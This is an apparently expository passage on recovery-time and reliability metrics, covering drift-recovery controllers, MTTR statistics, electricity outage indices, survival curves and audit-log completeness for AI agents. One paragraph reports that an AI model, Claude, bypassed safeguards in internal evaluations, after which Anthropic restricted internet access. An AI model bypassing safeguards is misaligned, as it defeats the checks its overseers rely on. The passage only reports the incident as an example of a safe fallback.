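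Adaptation causes a more lasting problem, because each parameter change can alter the failure rate. Suppose a controller's MTBF is 1,000 hours for the first half of a year, then drops to 100 hours after a bad update. If restoration takes 2.5 hours on average, availability falls from 99.8% to 97.6%. The full-year figure of 98.7% describes neither half, and it would overestimate the next year's availability if the update stays in place.

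The MTTR in the formula also has to cover all the time the system is down. If the waterworks has one incident like the invented one per 1,000 hours of normal running, counting the full 150 minutes gives about 22 hours of downtime a year. Counting only the 50 minutes of hands-on repair gives about seven.

Two systems with the same availability can pose very different risks. An MTBF of 2,000 hours with an MTTR of 10 hours gives the same 99.5% as Quanterion's example. The six-hour water tank described earlier would cover a half-hour outage but run dry during a 10-hour one.

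### Detection and response in a learning system

When a learned model drifts, there may be no broken part and no obvious moment of failure. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, start both of their clocks at the onset of drift, t₀, which they know because they built the data streams themselves:

$$T_{\text{det}}=\min\{t\ge t_0:\text{Alarm}_t=1\}-t_0$$

$$T_{\text{rec}}=\min\{t\ge t_0:R_t^{\star}\le\tau\}-t_0$$

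The detection delay is the number of steps until the first alarm. Recovery time is the number of steps until the deployed risk R* is at or below a threshold τ. For a classifier, R* is the error rate. The researchers set τ at 0.20, so a classifier that gets a fifth of its cases wrong counts as recovered.

Their controller, Drift2Act, monitors the inputs, the model's uncertainty and how well the model's stated confidence matches its results. It uses these signals to estimate the type of drift. It also requests the correct labels for a random sample of recent cases and uses them to calculate an upper bound on the error rate, which the researchers call a certificate. If the bound is at or below 20%, the controller chooses a correction that takes few resources, such as recalibration. Otherwise, it hands cases to a fallback, such as human review, and schedules a return to an earlier version of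 the model or a full retraining.

The researchers tested it on three streams of images. Camelyon17 contains medical images from several hospitals that acquire them differently, and the stream later returns to an earlier hospital. DomainNet moves between sketches, clip art, paintings, real images and quick drawings. For the synthetic stream, the researchers corrupted images, gradually changed which labels were correct and altered the style of a minority subgroup. Labels arrived 50 steps late. Every action had a cost, from 0.05 units for a label to 12 for retraining.

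They compared Drift2Act with four simpler methods and with a version that had no certificate. The first two columns of results and the cost are for Camelyon17:

| Method | Detection (steps) | Recovery (steps) | Recovery, DomainNet | Recovery, synthetic | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 22 | 210 | 260 | 185 | 3.2 |
| Constant adaptation | 18 | 74 | 110 | 66 | 58.0 |
| Scheduled retraining | 35 | 96 | 132 | 92 | 41.5 |
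| Abstaining when uncertain | 24 | 160 | 205 | 148 | 9.8 |
| Drift2Act without certificate | 19 | 98 | 141 | 84 | 18.7 |
| Drift2Act with certificate | 20 | 62 | 88 | 58 | 24.6 |

On Camelyon17, the alarm-only system detected drift after 22 steps and recovered after 210, while the certified controller detected it after 20 and recovered after 62. Almost all of the 148-step difference in recovery arose after the alarm, when the alarm-only system needed another 188 steps and the certified controller needed 42. Constant adaptation detected the drift slightly sooner than the certified controller but recovered later, at more than twice the cost.

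All six methods used the same monitoring signals, so the experiment mainly compared responses, and its results do not mean that detection is unimportant. In the Philadelphia incident, by contrast, detection took longer than the response. Discovery took 72 days, and the test was halted promptly afterwards. An operator who records both intervals can see which one needs work.

The alarm-only system took no corrective action, yet it has a recovery time. Its error rate probably fell because the stream moved on to easier images, perhaps from the familiar hospital. A short recovery time therefore doesn't prove that the response worked, and an operator needs to know how long the same disturbance lasts when nobody intervenes.

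The published figures also conflict. Lamaakal and colleagues define a safety violation as a step at which the deployed risk exceeds the threshold. The alarm-only system took 210 steps to recover, so by their definitions it must have had at least 210 violations, but they report 46. They report no violations for the certified controller, which would make its recovery time zero instead of 62 steps. The same conflict affects every method on all three streams, so the researchers must have counted either violations or recovery time differently from how they defined them. The certified controller recovered fastest on every stream, which gives the ranking some support, but the step counts are less reliable.

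### The depth of the loss

Recovery time does not measure how badly a system performs while it is recovering. A controller that loses a tenth of its output for ten hours has the same recovery time as one that loses all of it for ten hours. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, combine depth and length in the drop-area ratio:

$$\text{Drop-area ratio}=1-\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{changing}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{steady}}}$$

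AUC is the area under the curve of performance over time. The ratio is the AUC lost when conditions change, divided by the AUC of a run in which they stay the same. Over 100 hours, a controller that loses a tenth of its output for ten hours has a ratio of 0.01, and one that loses all of its output for ten hours has a ratio of 0.10. A controller that loses a fifth of its output for 50 hours also has a ratio of 0.10, so the recovery time should be reported with the ratio.

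Wang and colleagues used both measures on controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards by trial and error. Their method makes the controller's actions more random when its predictions become less accurate, so that it tries alternatives, and less random when conditions settle. They measured recovery from an abrupt change as the share of all training steps that passed before performance first returned to its earlier level.

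On five simulated robot tasks, the method shortened recovery time, but the drop-area ratio changed little. With the learning algorithm SAC, average recovery time fell from 11.9% to 6.5% of training, while the ratio fell from 0.33 to 0.30. With another algorithm, PPO, recovery time fell from 10.1% to 6.8%, while the ratio rose from 0.25 to 0.27.

The choice of baseline explains much of the difference. Each ratio compares a controller with its own steady run, and the method improved the steady runs too. With ordinary SAC's steady score set to 1.00, the method raised the steady score to 1.24 and the score under abrupt changes from 0.67 to 0.87. The controller therefore performed about 30% better during the changes, although the ratio barely moved. Reports should include scores on a common scale alongside the ratio when the compared systems differ in steady performance.

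The ratio can also be negative. On a simple navigation task, PPO with the new method scored −0.03 under abrupt changes, meaning it did slightly better than in its steady run. Because the ratio covers the whole run, good performance late can offset a severe loss earlier. Outside a simulation, an operator also has no second run without the change, and has to estimate steady performance from a forecast or a similar system. An error in that estimate causes an error in the ratio.

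### What counts as recovered

Wang and colleagues count a system as recovered when its performance returns to its old level. This target makes sense after a temporary fault, but after a lasting change the system may never be able to reach it, in which case the clock never stops. The target is also too easy if the system was already performing badly before the change.

The alternative is a fixed threshold for acceptable performance, as in the Drift2Act experiment. Raising the permitted error rate from 20% to 25% would shorten the measured recovery time without improving the system, so operators should set the threshold before an incident. The published formula can also be misleading when drift is gradual. If the error rate is still 10% when drift begins, it is already below the threshold, so the formula gives a recovery time of zero even if the rate later climbs to 40%. Starting the clock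 when the error rate first exceeds the threshold avoids this.

Both definitions stop the clock at the first return, which rewards relapses. Suppose chlorine at the waterworks goes above the limit again from 04:50 to 05:10. Counting each first return gives two incidents of 150 and 20 minutes, so the relapse lowers the mean from 150 minutes to 85. A holding period h corrects this:

$$T=\min\{t\ge t_f: R_s\le\tau\ \text{for every } s \text{ from } t \text{ to } t+h\}-t_f$$

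Here t_f is the time of failure, R is the monitored quantity and τ is its limit. With a holding period of one hour, the waterworks has a single 190-minute incident, from 02:00 to 05:10, and can confirm the recovery at 06:10. A longer holding period catches more relapses but may merge separate failures, so the report should include the length of the holding period.

Confirmation takes longer when outcomes arrive late. If labels arrive 50 steps late, Drift2Act's certificate covers only cases that are at least 50 steps old. When the controller detected drift on Camelyon17 after 20 steps, the certificate could still cover only cases from before the change. Confirmation also takes many labels. The formula in the paper's proof gives a margin of 25 percentage points for a sample of 100 cases with a 5% chance of error, before any allowance for repeated checks. Even 100 cases without a mistake would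 therefore not be enough to certify an error rate below 20%, which would take at least 173 such cases.

Some systems can be made safe long before they work again. IADC Lexicon's *Mean Overall Repairing Time* notes that when a plant's safety system has failed, the risk disappears as soon as the plant is in a safe state, for example stopped. If the waterworks had closed its outlet at 02:45, it would have protected customers from further overdosed water after 45 minutes, but restoring the supply would have taken much longer. Operators should report the time to safety and the time to restored service separately.

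Anthropic's response to the false tip and similar incidents had the same two parts. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company restricted live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. The restriction is a safe fallback. Normal testing had not yet been restored when the company announced it, so a table of recovery times would list the case as censored.

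A system can also appear to recover by handing its work to people. When Drift2Act is allowed to abstain, its deployed risk covers only the cases it still decides. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 cases wrong. If it passes the 40 hardest cases to human reviewers, and these include 20 of the errors, it makes 10 errors in the remaining 60. Its measured error rate falls from 30% to 17%, below the threshold, although the model has not improved.

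Lamaakal and colleagues include a minimum share of automated cases in their safety requirement, to exclude systems that pass by abstaining on nearly everything. Their main results do not include the automated share for any method, so it is unclear how much of the certified controller's faster recovery came from handing cases to people. A recovery time for a system that hands over cases should be reported with the automated share and the time until that share returns to its usual level. The reviewers' error rate matters too, because a sudden rise in their workload can shift mistakes from the model to the reviewers. Each handover may also count as an override.

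## Why average recovery time misleads, and what to report with it

Average recovery time can mislead even when everyone agrees on when to start and stop timing. Most failures end quickly and a few last much longer, so the mean depends heavily on those few. The mean also changes with the mix of incidents, even if each kind takes as long to repair as before.

### Why repair times are skewed

NASA's *Mean Time to Repair Predictions*, a guide that draws on the International Space Station programme, describes the pattern in hardware. Usually a technician quickly swaps the failed unit for a spare. Occasionally the fault is hard to diagnose or a rusted nut holds the part in place, and the job takes many times longer.

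Repair times like these often come close to a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. A normal distribution tends to arise when many small effects add up, and a lognormal one when they multiply. For example, a missing manual may double the time a diagnosis takes, and a tired engineer may double it again. If μ is the mean of the logarithms and σ is their standard deviation, then

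$$\text{median}=e^{\mu}\qquad \text{mean}=e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}\qquad \text{95th percentile}=e^{\mu+1.645\sigma}$$

The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) analyzes 46 repairs of a ground electronic system, which took between 0.2 and 24.5 hours. The natural logarithms of these times have a mean of 0.659 and a standard deviation of 1.114. A lognormal distribution with those values has a median of 1.93 hours, a mean of 3.60 hours and a 95th percentile of 12.08 hours. In the raw data, 32 of the 46 repairs were shorter than the mean. The two longest took 46.5 of the 166 total hours, and without them the mean would be 2.7 hours.

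Maintainability engineers therefore paired the mean with a "maximum", which the handbook defines as the time within which technicians complete a stated percentage of repairs, such as 95%. The Department of Defense's test standard, *MIL-STD-471A* (1975), already included a test for requirements that combined a mean and a percentile. Under such a requirement, a contractor cannot offset too many very long repairs with many quick ones.

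Some repair times are not skewed. According to the handbook, times for simple removal and replacement jobs tend to follow a normal distribution. Its example is a set of 20 repairs that took between 6.5 and 52 minutes. Under that distribution the mean and the median are both about 29 minutes, so the mean describes a typical repair well.

### A real improvement that the mean misses

Operators often use MTTR to judge whether a new tool or procedure has helped. In the 2021 Google report *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič tested whether MTTR works for this purpose. He repeatedly drew two groups of incidents from each of three companies' records, shortened every incident in one group by 10%, and compared the groups' means. Every simulation therefore included a real improvement.

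Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?*, an article from a software vendor, quotes the results. Nash (2022), in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, gives the sizes of the records:

| Company | Incidents on record | Simulations in which MTTR got worse | Simulations showing a gain of at least 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 798 | 38% | 49% |
| B | 350 | 40% | 50% |
| C | 2,186 | 20% | 64% |

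At companies A and B, a manager relying on MTTR would have concluded about two times in five that a working product had slowed recovery. When Davidovič compared groups without shortening recovery times in either, the mean still often appeared to improve or worsen considerably.

Courtney Nash runs the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a collection of public reports on software failures. In *Rethinking Reliability* (2022), Nash describes repeating the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. MTTR rose about a third of the time, even though the simulation had shortened the incidents. Nash reports in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* that only a company with thousands of incidents came close to a usable signal, and even its results were sometimes wrong. VOID's reports have urged organisations to stop using MTTR and similar averages.

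Nash also found almost no correlation between how long an incident lasted and how severe the company had rated it. Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) examines 591 incidents from 2025 at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The longest lasted about 18 days and was rated minor, while the longest critical one lasted 7 hours and 40 minutes.

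This supports reporting severity alongside duration, but it is a weak reason to stop measuring duration, because total harm depends on both. Nash suggests counting the people and teams who respond to each incident, and studying near misses. The manager of the waterworks described earlier could learn from these how much effort an incident took, but not how long customers received overdosed water.

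People still use MTTR despite the criticism. In a podcast Google (2026) recorded at the SREcon Americas conference, two software resilience specialists complained that a keynote talk had brought it back.

### How many incidents a comparison needs

Benninghoff's *Measuring Incident Duration* agrees that organisations should abandon the mean, but argues that they should keep the durations and analyse them differently. It compares geometric means, which are calculated by averaging the logarithms of the durations and converting the result back into minutes. For lognormal data, the geometric mean estimates the median, so a few very long incidents affect it much less than they affect the ordinary mean.

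The analysis starts from company B in Davidovič's study, where the median incident lasted 67 minutes and the 95th percentile was 528. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.25 for the natural logarithm of incident duration. Benninghoff then simulated 10,000 before-and-after comparisons for each combination of group size and improvement, and counted how often a t-test on the logarithms detected the change. The test detected a 10% cut in duration 8% of the time with 100 incidents in each group, 47% with 1,000 and 96% with 4,000. With 100 incidents in each group, it detected a 50% cut 97.5% of the time.

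A standard formula gives nearly the same answers. A 10% cut multiplies every duration by 0.9, so it lowers every logarithm by 0.105 and leaves their spread unchanged. With n incidents in each group, the difference between the two average logarithms has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate reports a change when that difference exceeds 1.960 standard errors. To pass that threshold 95% of the time, the true shift δ must be another 1.645 standard errors beyond it. Setting δ equal to 3.605 standard errors and solving for n gives

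$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(1.960+1.645)^2}{\delta^2}$$

With σ = 1.25, the numerator is 40.6. The required number of incidents falls with the square of the shift:

| True cut in duration | Shift in the logarithm, δ | Incidents needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.105 | 3,660 |
| 25% | 0.288 | 490 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 85 |
| 80% | 1.609 | 16 |

Benninghoff's 4,000 and 100 are round numbers slightly above the minimum, which is why their success rates exceed 95%.

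The same spread explains Davidovič's result at company B. When σ is 1.25, the standard deviation of the durations themselves is 1.94 times their mean. According to Nash, company B had 103 incidents in 2019. If an analyst splits them into two groups of about 51, the standard error of the difference between the means is about 37% of the mean. A 10% improvement is only about a quarter of that, so the improved group should have the longer average recovery time about 39% of the time, compared with 40% in the simulation.

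Benninghoff reports that Davidovič found the geometric mean usable from about 500 incidents, far fewer than 4,000. The two figures may differ because they rest on different standards of proof. If recovery time were cut by 10%, with 500 incidents per group, the geometric mean would fall about 91% of the time, but the t-test would detect the cut only about 27% of the time.

At 100 incidents a year, collecting 4,000 before a change and 4,000 after it would take 80 years. An adaptive controller would have altered itself many times by then. Benninghoff suggests pooling incidents from many organisations. Operators can also create incidents by injecting faults, and *MIL-STD-471A* has an appendix on choosing tasks for simulated failures. If engineers inject the same faults into the old and new versions, much of the variation between faults cancels out. With a correlation of 0.9 between the logarithms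 of the paired recovery times, about 370 pairs would be enough to detect a 10% cut in recovery time.

Dark Reading's *Why Mean Time to Repair No Longer Serves* reports Nash's view that MTTR suited the manufacturing equipment that engineers devised it for, because repair times there were reasonably consistent. The handbook's figures for ground electronics suggest that repair times were less consistent for at least some hardware. Their σ of 1.11 is close to company B's 1.25, so the same problem would arise.

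Very long software incidents may also be much more common than a lognormal distribution predicts. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* argues that incident durations follow a power law, which would have this effect. Its simulation drew 25 incidents a month from a power law with a mean of 15 minutes. The monthly average started below 5 minutes, rose to about 12 in the third month, drifted back down and then jumped in the twelfth, although the process had not changed. The simulation is a deliberately hard case, because its exponent is 2.04 and a power law with an exponent of 2 or below has no finite mean. The logarithms of power-law durations have a finite spread, so Benninghoff's approach would still work for a change that shortens every incident by the same percentage.

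Real changes rarely do that, which limits what the geometric mean can establish. Suppose a new procedure halves the 23 shortest repair times in the handbook's data and leaves the others unchanged. The geometric mean falls by 29%, but total repair time falls by only 6%. Halving the two longest repair times instead would cut the total by 14% and the geometric mean by 3%. An operator who wants to reduce downtime should therefore measure downtime as well.

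### When better repair raises the mean

An improvement can also raise the mean recovery time by eliminating short incidents. Suppose a controller has ten incidents in a year, six lasting 5 minutes and four lasting 120. The total is 510 minutes and the mean is 51. The operator then installs an automatic repair that fixes the six short faults before they cause a failure. The four long incidents remain, so the total falls to 480 minutes but the mean rises to 120.

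| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10 | 4 |
| Total downtime (minutes) | 510 | 480 |
| Mean (minutes) | 51 | 120 |
| Median (minutes) | 5 | 120 |
| Share over within 30 minutes | 60% | 0% |
| Incidents longer than 60 minutes | 4 | 4 |

The mean rises even though there are fewer incidents and each remaining one takes exactly as long as before. The median rises by an even larger factor, so reporting it instead does not help. Conversely, a bad update that adds ten more 5-minute failures to the original ten would cut the mean from 51 minutes to 28. A bonus tied to MTTR would reward that update. *Incident Management Metrics That Matter* (de Vesine and Luck, 2025) warns that MTTR creates perverse incentives.

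The effect matters particularly for systems that repair themselves, because automation usually handles familiar faults first and leaves people the unfamiliar ones, which take longer. Surfing Complexity similarly argues that the failures remaining in reliable systems in general tend to be the complicated ones.

Customers' experience of the same outages can differ greatly from the mean. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, explains this with the inspection paradox. A two-hour outage affects far more customers than a five-minute one, simply because more of them try to use the service while it lasts. The average length of outage in which a customer lands is

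$$\frac{E[X^2]}{E[X]}$$

where X is the length of an outage and E means the average over outages. For the ten incidents this is 113 minutes, more than twice the mean. After the automatic repair it is 120, so customers who run into an outage would hardly notice a difference. In Brooker's example, the median outage lasts 30 minutes and one in a hundred lasts longer than 10 hours. The mean is just over an hour, but the average customer lands in an outage of about six hours. Brooker's formula has an extra factor of one half because it gives the remaining wait, which averages about three hours.

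### The same effect in electricity supply

Electricity companies avoid part of this problem by publishing frequency and duration separately. Power Quality Blog's *Part 2 Reliability* (2021) defines their two main indices. The system average interruption frequency index, SAIFI, is the number of customer interruptions divided by the number of customers served. The system average interruption duration index, SAIDI, is the total time that customers were without power, divided by the number of customers served. *Power System Reliability*, a teaching page, divides one by the other to get the customer average interruption duration index, CAIDI. If interruption i lasts Dᵢ minutes and affects Nᵢ of the N customers, then

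$$\text{SAIFI}=\frac{\sum N_i}{N}\qquad \text{SAIDI}=\frac{\sum N_iD_i}{N}\qquad \text{CAIDI}=\frac{\text{SAIDI}}{\text{SAIFI}}$$

CAIDI is thus a mean recovery time that weights each incident by the number of customers it affects. If each of the ten incidents had cut off every customer, the automatic repair would lower SAIFI from 10 to 4 and SAIDI from 510 minutes to 480, but raise CAIDI from 51 minutes to 120. Anyone who sees all three can tell that the service improved.

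The result also depends on which interruptions count. According to Electricity Canada's *System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI)*, the US-based Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) sets a five-minute limit for "momentary" outages, which do not count against a utility. Canadian utilities use one minute. Under the five-minute rule, the six short incidents would have been excluded, and CAIDI would have been 120 minutes both before and after the repair.

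A single storm can dominate a year's figures. The guide for electricity reliability from IEEE (2004), known as Standard 1366, therefore has a rule for setting the worst days apart:

1. The utility calculates SAIDI for each day of the previous five years and leaves out days without interruptions.
2. It takes the natural logarithm of each daily value, then finds the mean α and the standard deviation β of these logarithms.
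3. It sets a threshold of e^(α + 2.5β) minutes for the coming year.
4. Any day in that year whose SAIDI exceeds the threshold is a "major event day", which the utility analyses and reports separately.

An interruption that runs past midnight counts towards the day it began. In the guide's example, a utility has 2,000 customers, of whom 200 lose power for 20 minutes and 700 lose it for 513.5 minutes, so SAIDI for the day is 181.7 minutes. If daily values were exactly lognormal, about 0.6% of days, or roughly two a year, would exceed the threshold. Because the utility fixes the threshold before the year starts, it cannot choose afterwards which bad days to leave out.

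Graham (2009) reported the figures for Inter-County Energy, a utility in Kentucky, which had a threshold of 12.3 minutes and four major event days in 2008:

| | Without major event days | All days |
|---|---|---|
| SAIFI (interruptions per customer) | 1.24 | 2.06 |
| SAIDI (minutes per customer) | 96.7 | 182.9 |
| CAIDI (minutes per interruption) | 78.0 | 88.8 |

Four days accounted for 47% of the year's lost minutes. Including those days changed CAIDI much less than SAIDI because they had many more interruptions as well as longer ones. The state's form made the figures for all days optional, so a utility could have left out nearly half of its customers' time without power.

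Removing major event days can also distort comparisons between years. LUMA's *Motion in Compliance* (2025), a filing by the company that runs Puerto Rico's grid, objects to a comparison of SAIDI in the 2023 and 2024 financial years because the 2023 figure excluded 37 days for Hurricane Fiona. LUMA had an obvious interest in explaining away a worse result in 2024, but the objection has some force. Excluding 37 days removes any ordinary faults in a tenth of the year, but the total is still divided by the same number of customers. If ordinary faults occurred evenly through the year, this would make 2023 look about 10% better than it was. Dividing by the number of remaining days would correct for this.

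No simple replacement for the rule has emerged. Eto, LaCommare and colleagues (2016) tested several alternatives in *Evaluating the Performance of the IEEE Standard 1366 Method*, and each made the yearly figures steadier for some utilities but more erratic for others. The operator of a control system could apply the same rule to the time the system spends outside its limits each day, if the operator publishes the figures both with and without the worst days. Estimating how bad a future worst day could be is a separate task that belongs with tail events.

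### What to report

A report should first give the number of incidents and the total time outside limits. Readers who want the MTTR can divide the total time by the number of incidents. The software company GitLab's *Incident Metrics* sets three targets: keep MTTR below 30 minutes, mitigate more than 80% of serious incidents within 30 minutes, and bring the number that take longer than 60 minutes towards zero. In the ten-incident example, the automatic repair would lower the percentage mitigated within 30 minutes from 60% to zero but leave the count of long incidents at four. The count is the safer target because removing short incidents cannot change it.

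The report should give the distribution next, with quantiles such as the median and the 90th and 95th percentiles. If there are only a few dozen incidents, the operator can list every duration. High quantiles from small samples are uncertain. In the handbook's data, the second-longest repair took 22 hours and the third-longest took 10.3, so the 95th percentile of 12.08 hours comes mostly from the fitted lognormal curve. Brooker prefers not to assume any particular distribution. A report should state whether its quantiles come from the data or from a fitted curve.

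The report should also list which incidents were excluded. Surfing Complexity left out Cloudflare's billing incidents, the longest of which lasted 223 days, and incidents whose duration it could not extract automatically. A single 223-day incident among 600 would raise the mean by about nine hours.

A survival curve, which shows the share of incidents still open at each time after failure, can include censored cases, those that had not ended when data collection stopped. The usual estimate, named after the statisticians Kaplan and Meier, is

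$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here dᵢ is the number of incidents that end at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still open and under observation just before tᵢ. An incident that hasn't ended still counts in nᵢ for as long as it was observed.

In an invented set of eight incidents, five ended after 1, 2, 2, 5 and 12 hours. The other three had been open for 3, 8 and 30 hours when data collection stopped.

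| Hours since failure | Open and under observation just before | Ended | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 46.9% |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 23.4% |

The curve falls below 50% at 5 hours, so the estimated median is 5 hours. Dropping the three open cases would reduce the median to 2 hours, and no incident would appear to last longer than 12, although one had already lasted 30. The mean cannot be calculated from this curve without guessing how long the oldest case will last.

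The same curve shows how often recovery misses a deadline. *When the Clock Starts Ticking* applies survival analysis to simulated business disruptions. It models cyberattack recovery time in hours as lognormal, with μ = 3.0 and σ = 1.5, and sets a target of 24 hours. The median is 20 hours, which meets the target, but the mean is 62 hours and 45% of incidents are still open at 24 hours.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that open cases will take as long, on average, as others that have reached the same age. This is reasonable if they are open only because the year ended. If staff tend to mark the hardest incidents as "suspended" or pass them to a supplier, the assumption fails and the curve drops too fast. For an adaptive controller, analysts can also use the log of parameter changes to plot a separate curve for each version, although most versions will have too few incidents for more than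 a rough curve.

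## Audit completeness: the share of actions that left a usable record

Operators can only time a recovery if something recorded the failure, which is one reason to measure audit completeness. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), which describes a design for software that supervises AI agents, defines audit completeness as a requirement that every action with side effects leave a record of its lineage, meaning what the agent observed, which rule allowed the action and what happened. People must also be able to search the log and detect any tampering.

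A system either meets or fails a requirement that every action leave a usable record. To express audit completeness as a percentage, an analyst has to decide which events count as actions and which records count as usable, and then find out how many actions there were.

### Actions and usable records

Suppose the chlorine controller at the waterworks described earlier checks the water once a second and changes the dose 40 times a day. Its log holds every check that led to no change, but only 20 of the 40 dose changes. The log is 99.98% complete if each of the day's 86,400 checks counts as an action, but only 50% complete if just the dose changes count. The lower figure is more useful because it measures the actions that affect customers.

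Refused actions are harder to classify. Sharma and Shah's definition covers only actions with side effects, and a refusal has none, but their design requires the system to log every request it denies or defers. Operators should count refusals too, since a run of them may be the first sign of an attack or of a controller that has adapted badly.

A usable record has five properties, and each can fail separately:

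| Property | Example of failure at the waterworks |
|---|---|
| The log contains the event | The dose changes while the logging program is restarting |
| The required fields are filled | The entry has a time and a dose but no outcome |
| The entry links to the inputs, the model version and the authority behind the action | Nobody can tell which sensor reading or parameters produced the dose |
| The entry is unaltered | Someone edits the dose after customers complain |
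| The entry is available in time | The entry reaches the control room after the incident, or the system deletes it before anyone investigates |

Linking an entry to a model version takes more work when the model keeps changing. A controller that saves 200 parameters of 8 bytes each, 40 times a second, produces 5.5 gigabytes a day. Saving the parameters once an hour and keeping all the inputs takes less storage. If the update rule always gives the same result from the same inputs, an investigator can recompute the parameters for any moment in between. Staff can test this by recomputing an hour of updates from one saved copy and comparing the result with the next.

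To make alterations visible, many logs use a hash, a short code computed from data that changes if any part of the data changes. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(r_i \,\Vert\, h_{i-1})$$

Here rᵢ is entry i, hᵢ is its hash, H is the hash function and the double bar joins the two pieces. Anyone who edits entry 300 must recompute every later hash to hide the change. Someone who controls the whole log can do that, or can delete the newest entries and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. The operator should therefore regularly send the latest hash to an outside party. Even then, the chain protects only entries that the system wrote.

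A record can also be lost after it is made. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder was working, but it kept only the latest two hours of sound. Nobody switched it off soon enough after landing, so it recorded over the event. Later that year, the US Congress passed a law requiring 25-hour recorders on airliners.

### Why the log cannot supply its own denominator

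If a system takes 1,000 actions but logs only 950, an analyst who divides the number of usable entries by 950 may get 100%, because the denominator leaves out the 50 unlogged actions.

Financial auditors also have to check for missing records. When a company publishes its accounts, its managers assert that the accounts include every transaction that belongs there, which auditors call the completeness assertion. To test it for sales, auditors pick delivery notes from the warehouse and look for the matching sales in the ledger. Picking sales from the ledger and checking them against delivery notes would only test whether the recorded sales took place. To find unrecorded debts, auditors examine payments made after the end of the year and check which were for goods received before it.

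Sequence numbers can reveal some lost records. If the system numbers each action before carrying it out, a jump from 411 to 413 in the log shows that an entry was lost, but actions that bypass the numbering leave no gap to detect.

When records are made at fixed intervals, the expected number can be calculated from the elapsed time. US rules require airliners built since August 2002 to record 88 flight parameters, each with a set range, accuracy and sampling interval. The recorder must run from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll and keep at least 25 hours of data. It must sample vertical acceleration eight times a second, so a two-hour flight should produce 57,600 readings. If the recorder holds 57,000, it is 99% complete for that parameter. Most consequential actions of a control system do not happen at fixed intervals, so operators have to estimate their number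 another way.

### Estimating what is missing

The most direct method is reconciliation, which means comparing the log with a separate record. The waterworks' dosing pump, for example, may count its own speed changes. If it counted 1,000 in a month and the log has entries for 950 of them, the log is 95% complete, assuming the pump counted every change.

An operator can estimate audit completeness by planting test events, harmless actions whose number is known in advance. If the operator sends 200 small dose commands to a disconnected spare pump and 190 appear in the log, the estimate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%. The tests must be indistinguishable from real commands to the logging program. They should also cover busy periods and restarts, when entries are most likely to get lost. Planted events test only the paths that the tester thought of, so they can miss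 new kinds of failure.

Capture–recapture needs a second record, but that record can be incomplete. Biologists who use the method to count fish catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch another batch and see what share is marked. For a control system, the log is the first catch and the network's traffic records can be the second.

Suppose the log holds 950 actions, the network records hold 900, and 855 actions appear in both. If the network records are a fair sample of all actions, the share of them that also appears in the log estimates the log's completeness, which is 855/900, or 95%. Call the log's count n₁, the network's count n₂, the number of matches m and the unknown total N. Setting n₁/N equal to m/n₂ gives

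$$\hat{N}=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{950\times 900}{855}=1{,}000$$

| | In network records | Not in network records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the log | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Not in the log | 45 | 5 (estimated) | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The two records together contain 995 different actions, and the method adds an estimated 5 that are in neither. The standard error of the total is about 2.4, so if the method's assumptions hold, the true total is probably between 995 and 1,005 and the log's completeness between 94.5% and 95.5%.

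Matching errors can easily cause a larger error than that. If the two clocks disagree and 18 true pairs fail to match, m falls to 837. The estimated total then rises to 1,022 and completeness falls to 93%, although the log has not changed. Matching by time alone is therefore risky. Sharma and Shah recommend giving each action an identifier that also appears in the operating system's records.

The 95% is only the share of actions that were recorded. Suppose 930 of the 950 entries have all their fields, 890 of those also link to their inputs, model version and authority, all 890 are unaltered, and 870 were available in time. Then 87% of the estimated 1,000 actions left a usable record. Dividing by the 950 entries in the log would give 92%. A report should include the count at each stage, because missing entries and late ones need different fixes.

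### When both records fail together

Capture–recapture assumes that the two records miss actions independently. Suppose a power cut stops both the log and the network recorder for an hour, while the controller runs on its battery and takes 200 more actions. The log still holds 950 actions and the network record 900, with 855 appearing in both. The estimated total stays at 1,000 and the log's estimated completeness at 95%, but the true total is 1,200 and the log is only 79% complete.

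If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of actions that each record holds, and p₁₂ is the share that both hold, the estimate will on average be close to

$$\hat{N}\approx N\,\frac{p_1p_2}{p_{12}}$$

When the records are independent, p₁₂ equals p₁p₂ and the estimate is right. When they tend to miss the same actions, p₁₂ exceeds p₁p₂, so the estimated total is too low and the log looks more complete than it is. If the second record is a backup that runs mainly when the log is down, few entries match, so the estimated total is too high and the log looks less complete than it is.

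This can also happen when the records fail only partly. Suppose each record captures 99% of 800 actions in quiet periods and 60% of 200 actions in busy ones, independently within each period. Each then holds 912 actions, and about 856 appear in both, which gives an estimated total of 972 and a completeness of 94%, when the true figure is 91%. Making separate estimates for quiet and busy periods removes this error, but not the one caused by the power cut, because neither record has any data for that hour.

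Recorders can fail together, as they did on the Jeju Air Boeing 737 that crashed at Muan airport in South Korea in December 2024, killing 179 people. The flight data recorder and cockpit voice recorder had both stopped about four minutes before the crash, so investigators had to turn to other evidence for those minutes, such as air traffic control records and video of the crash.

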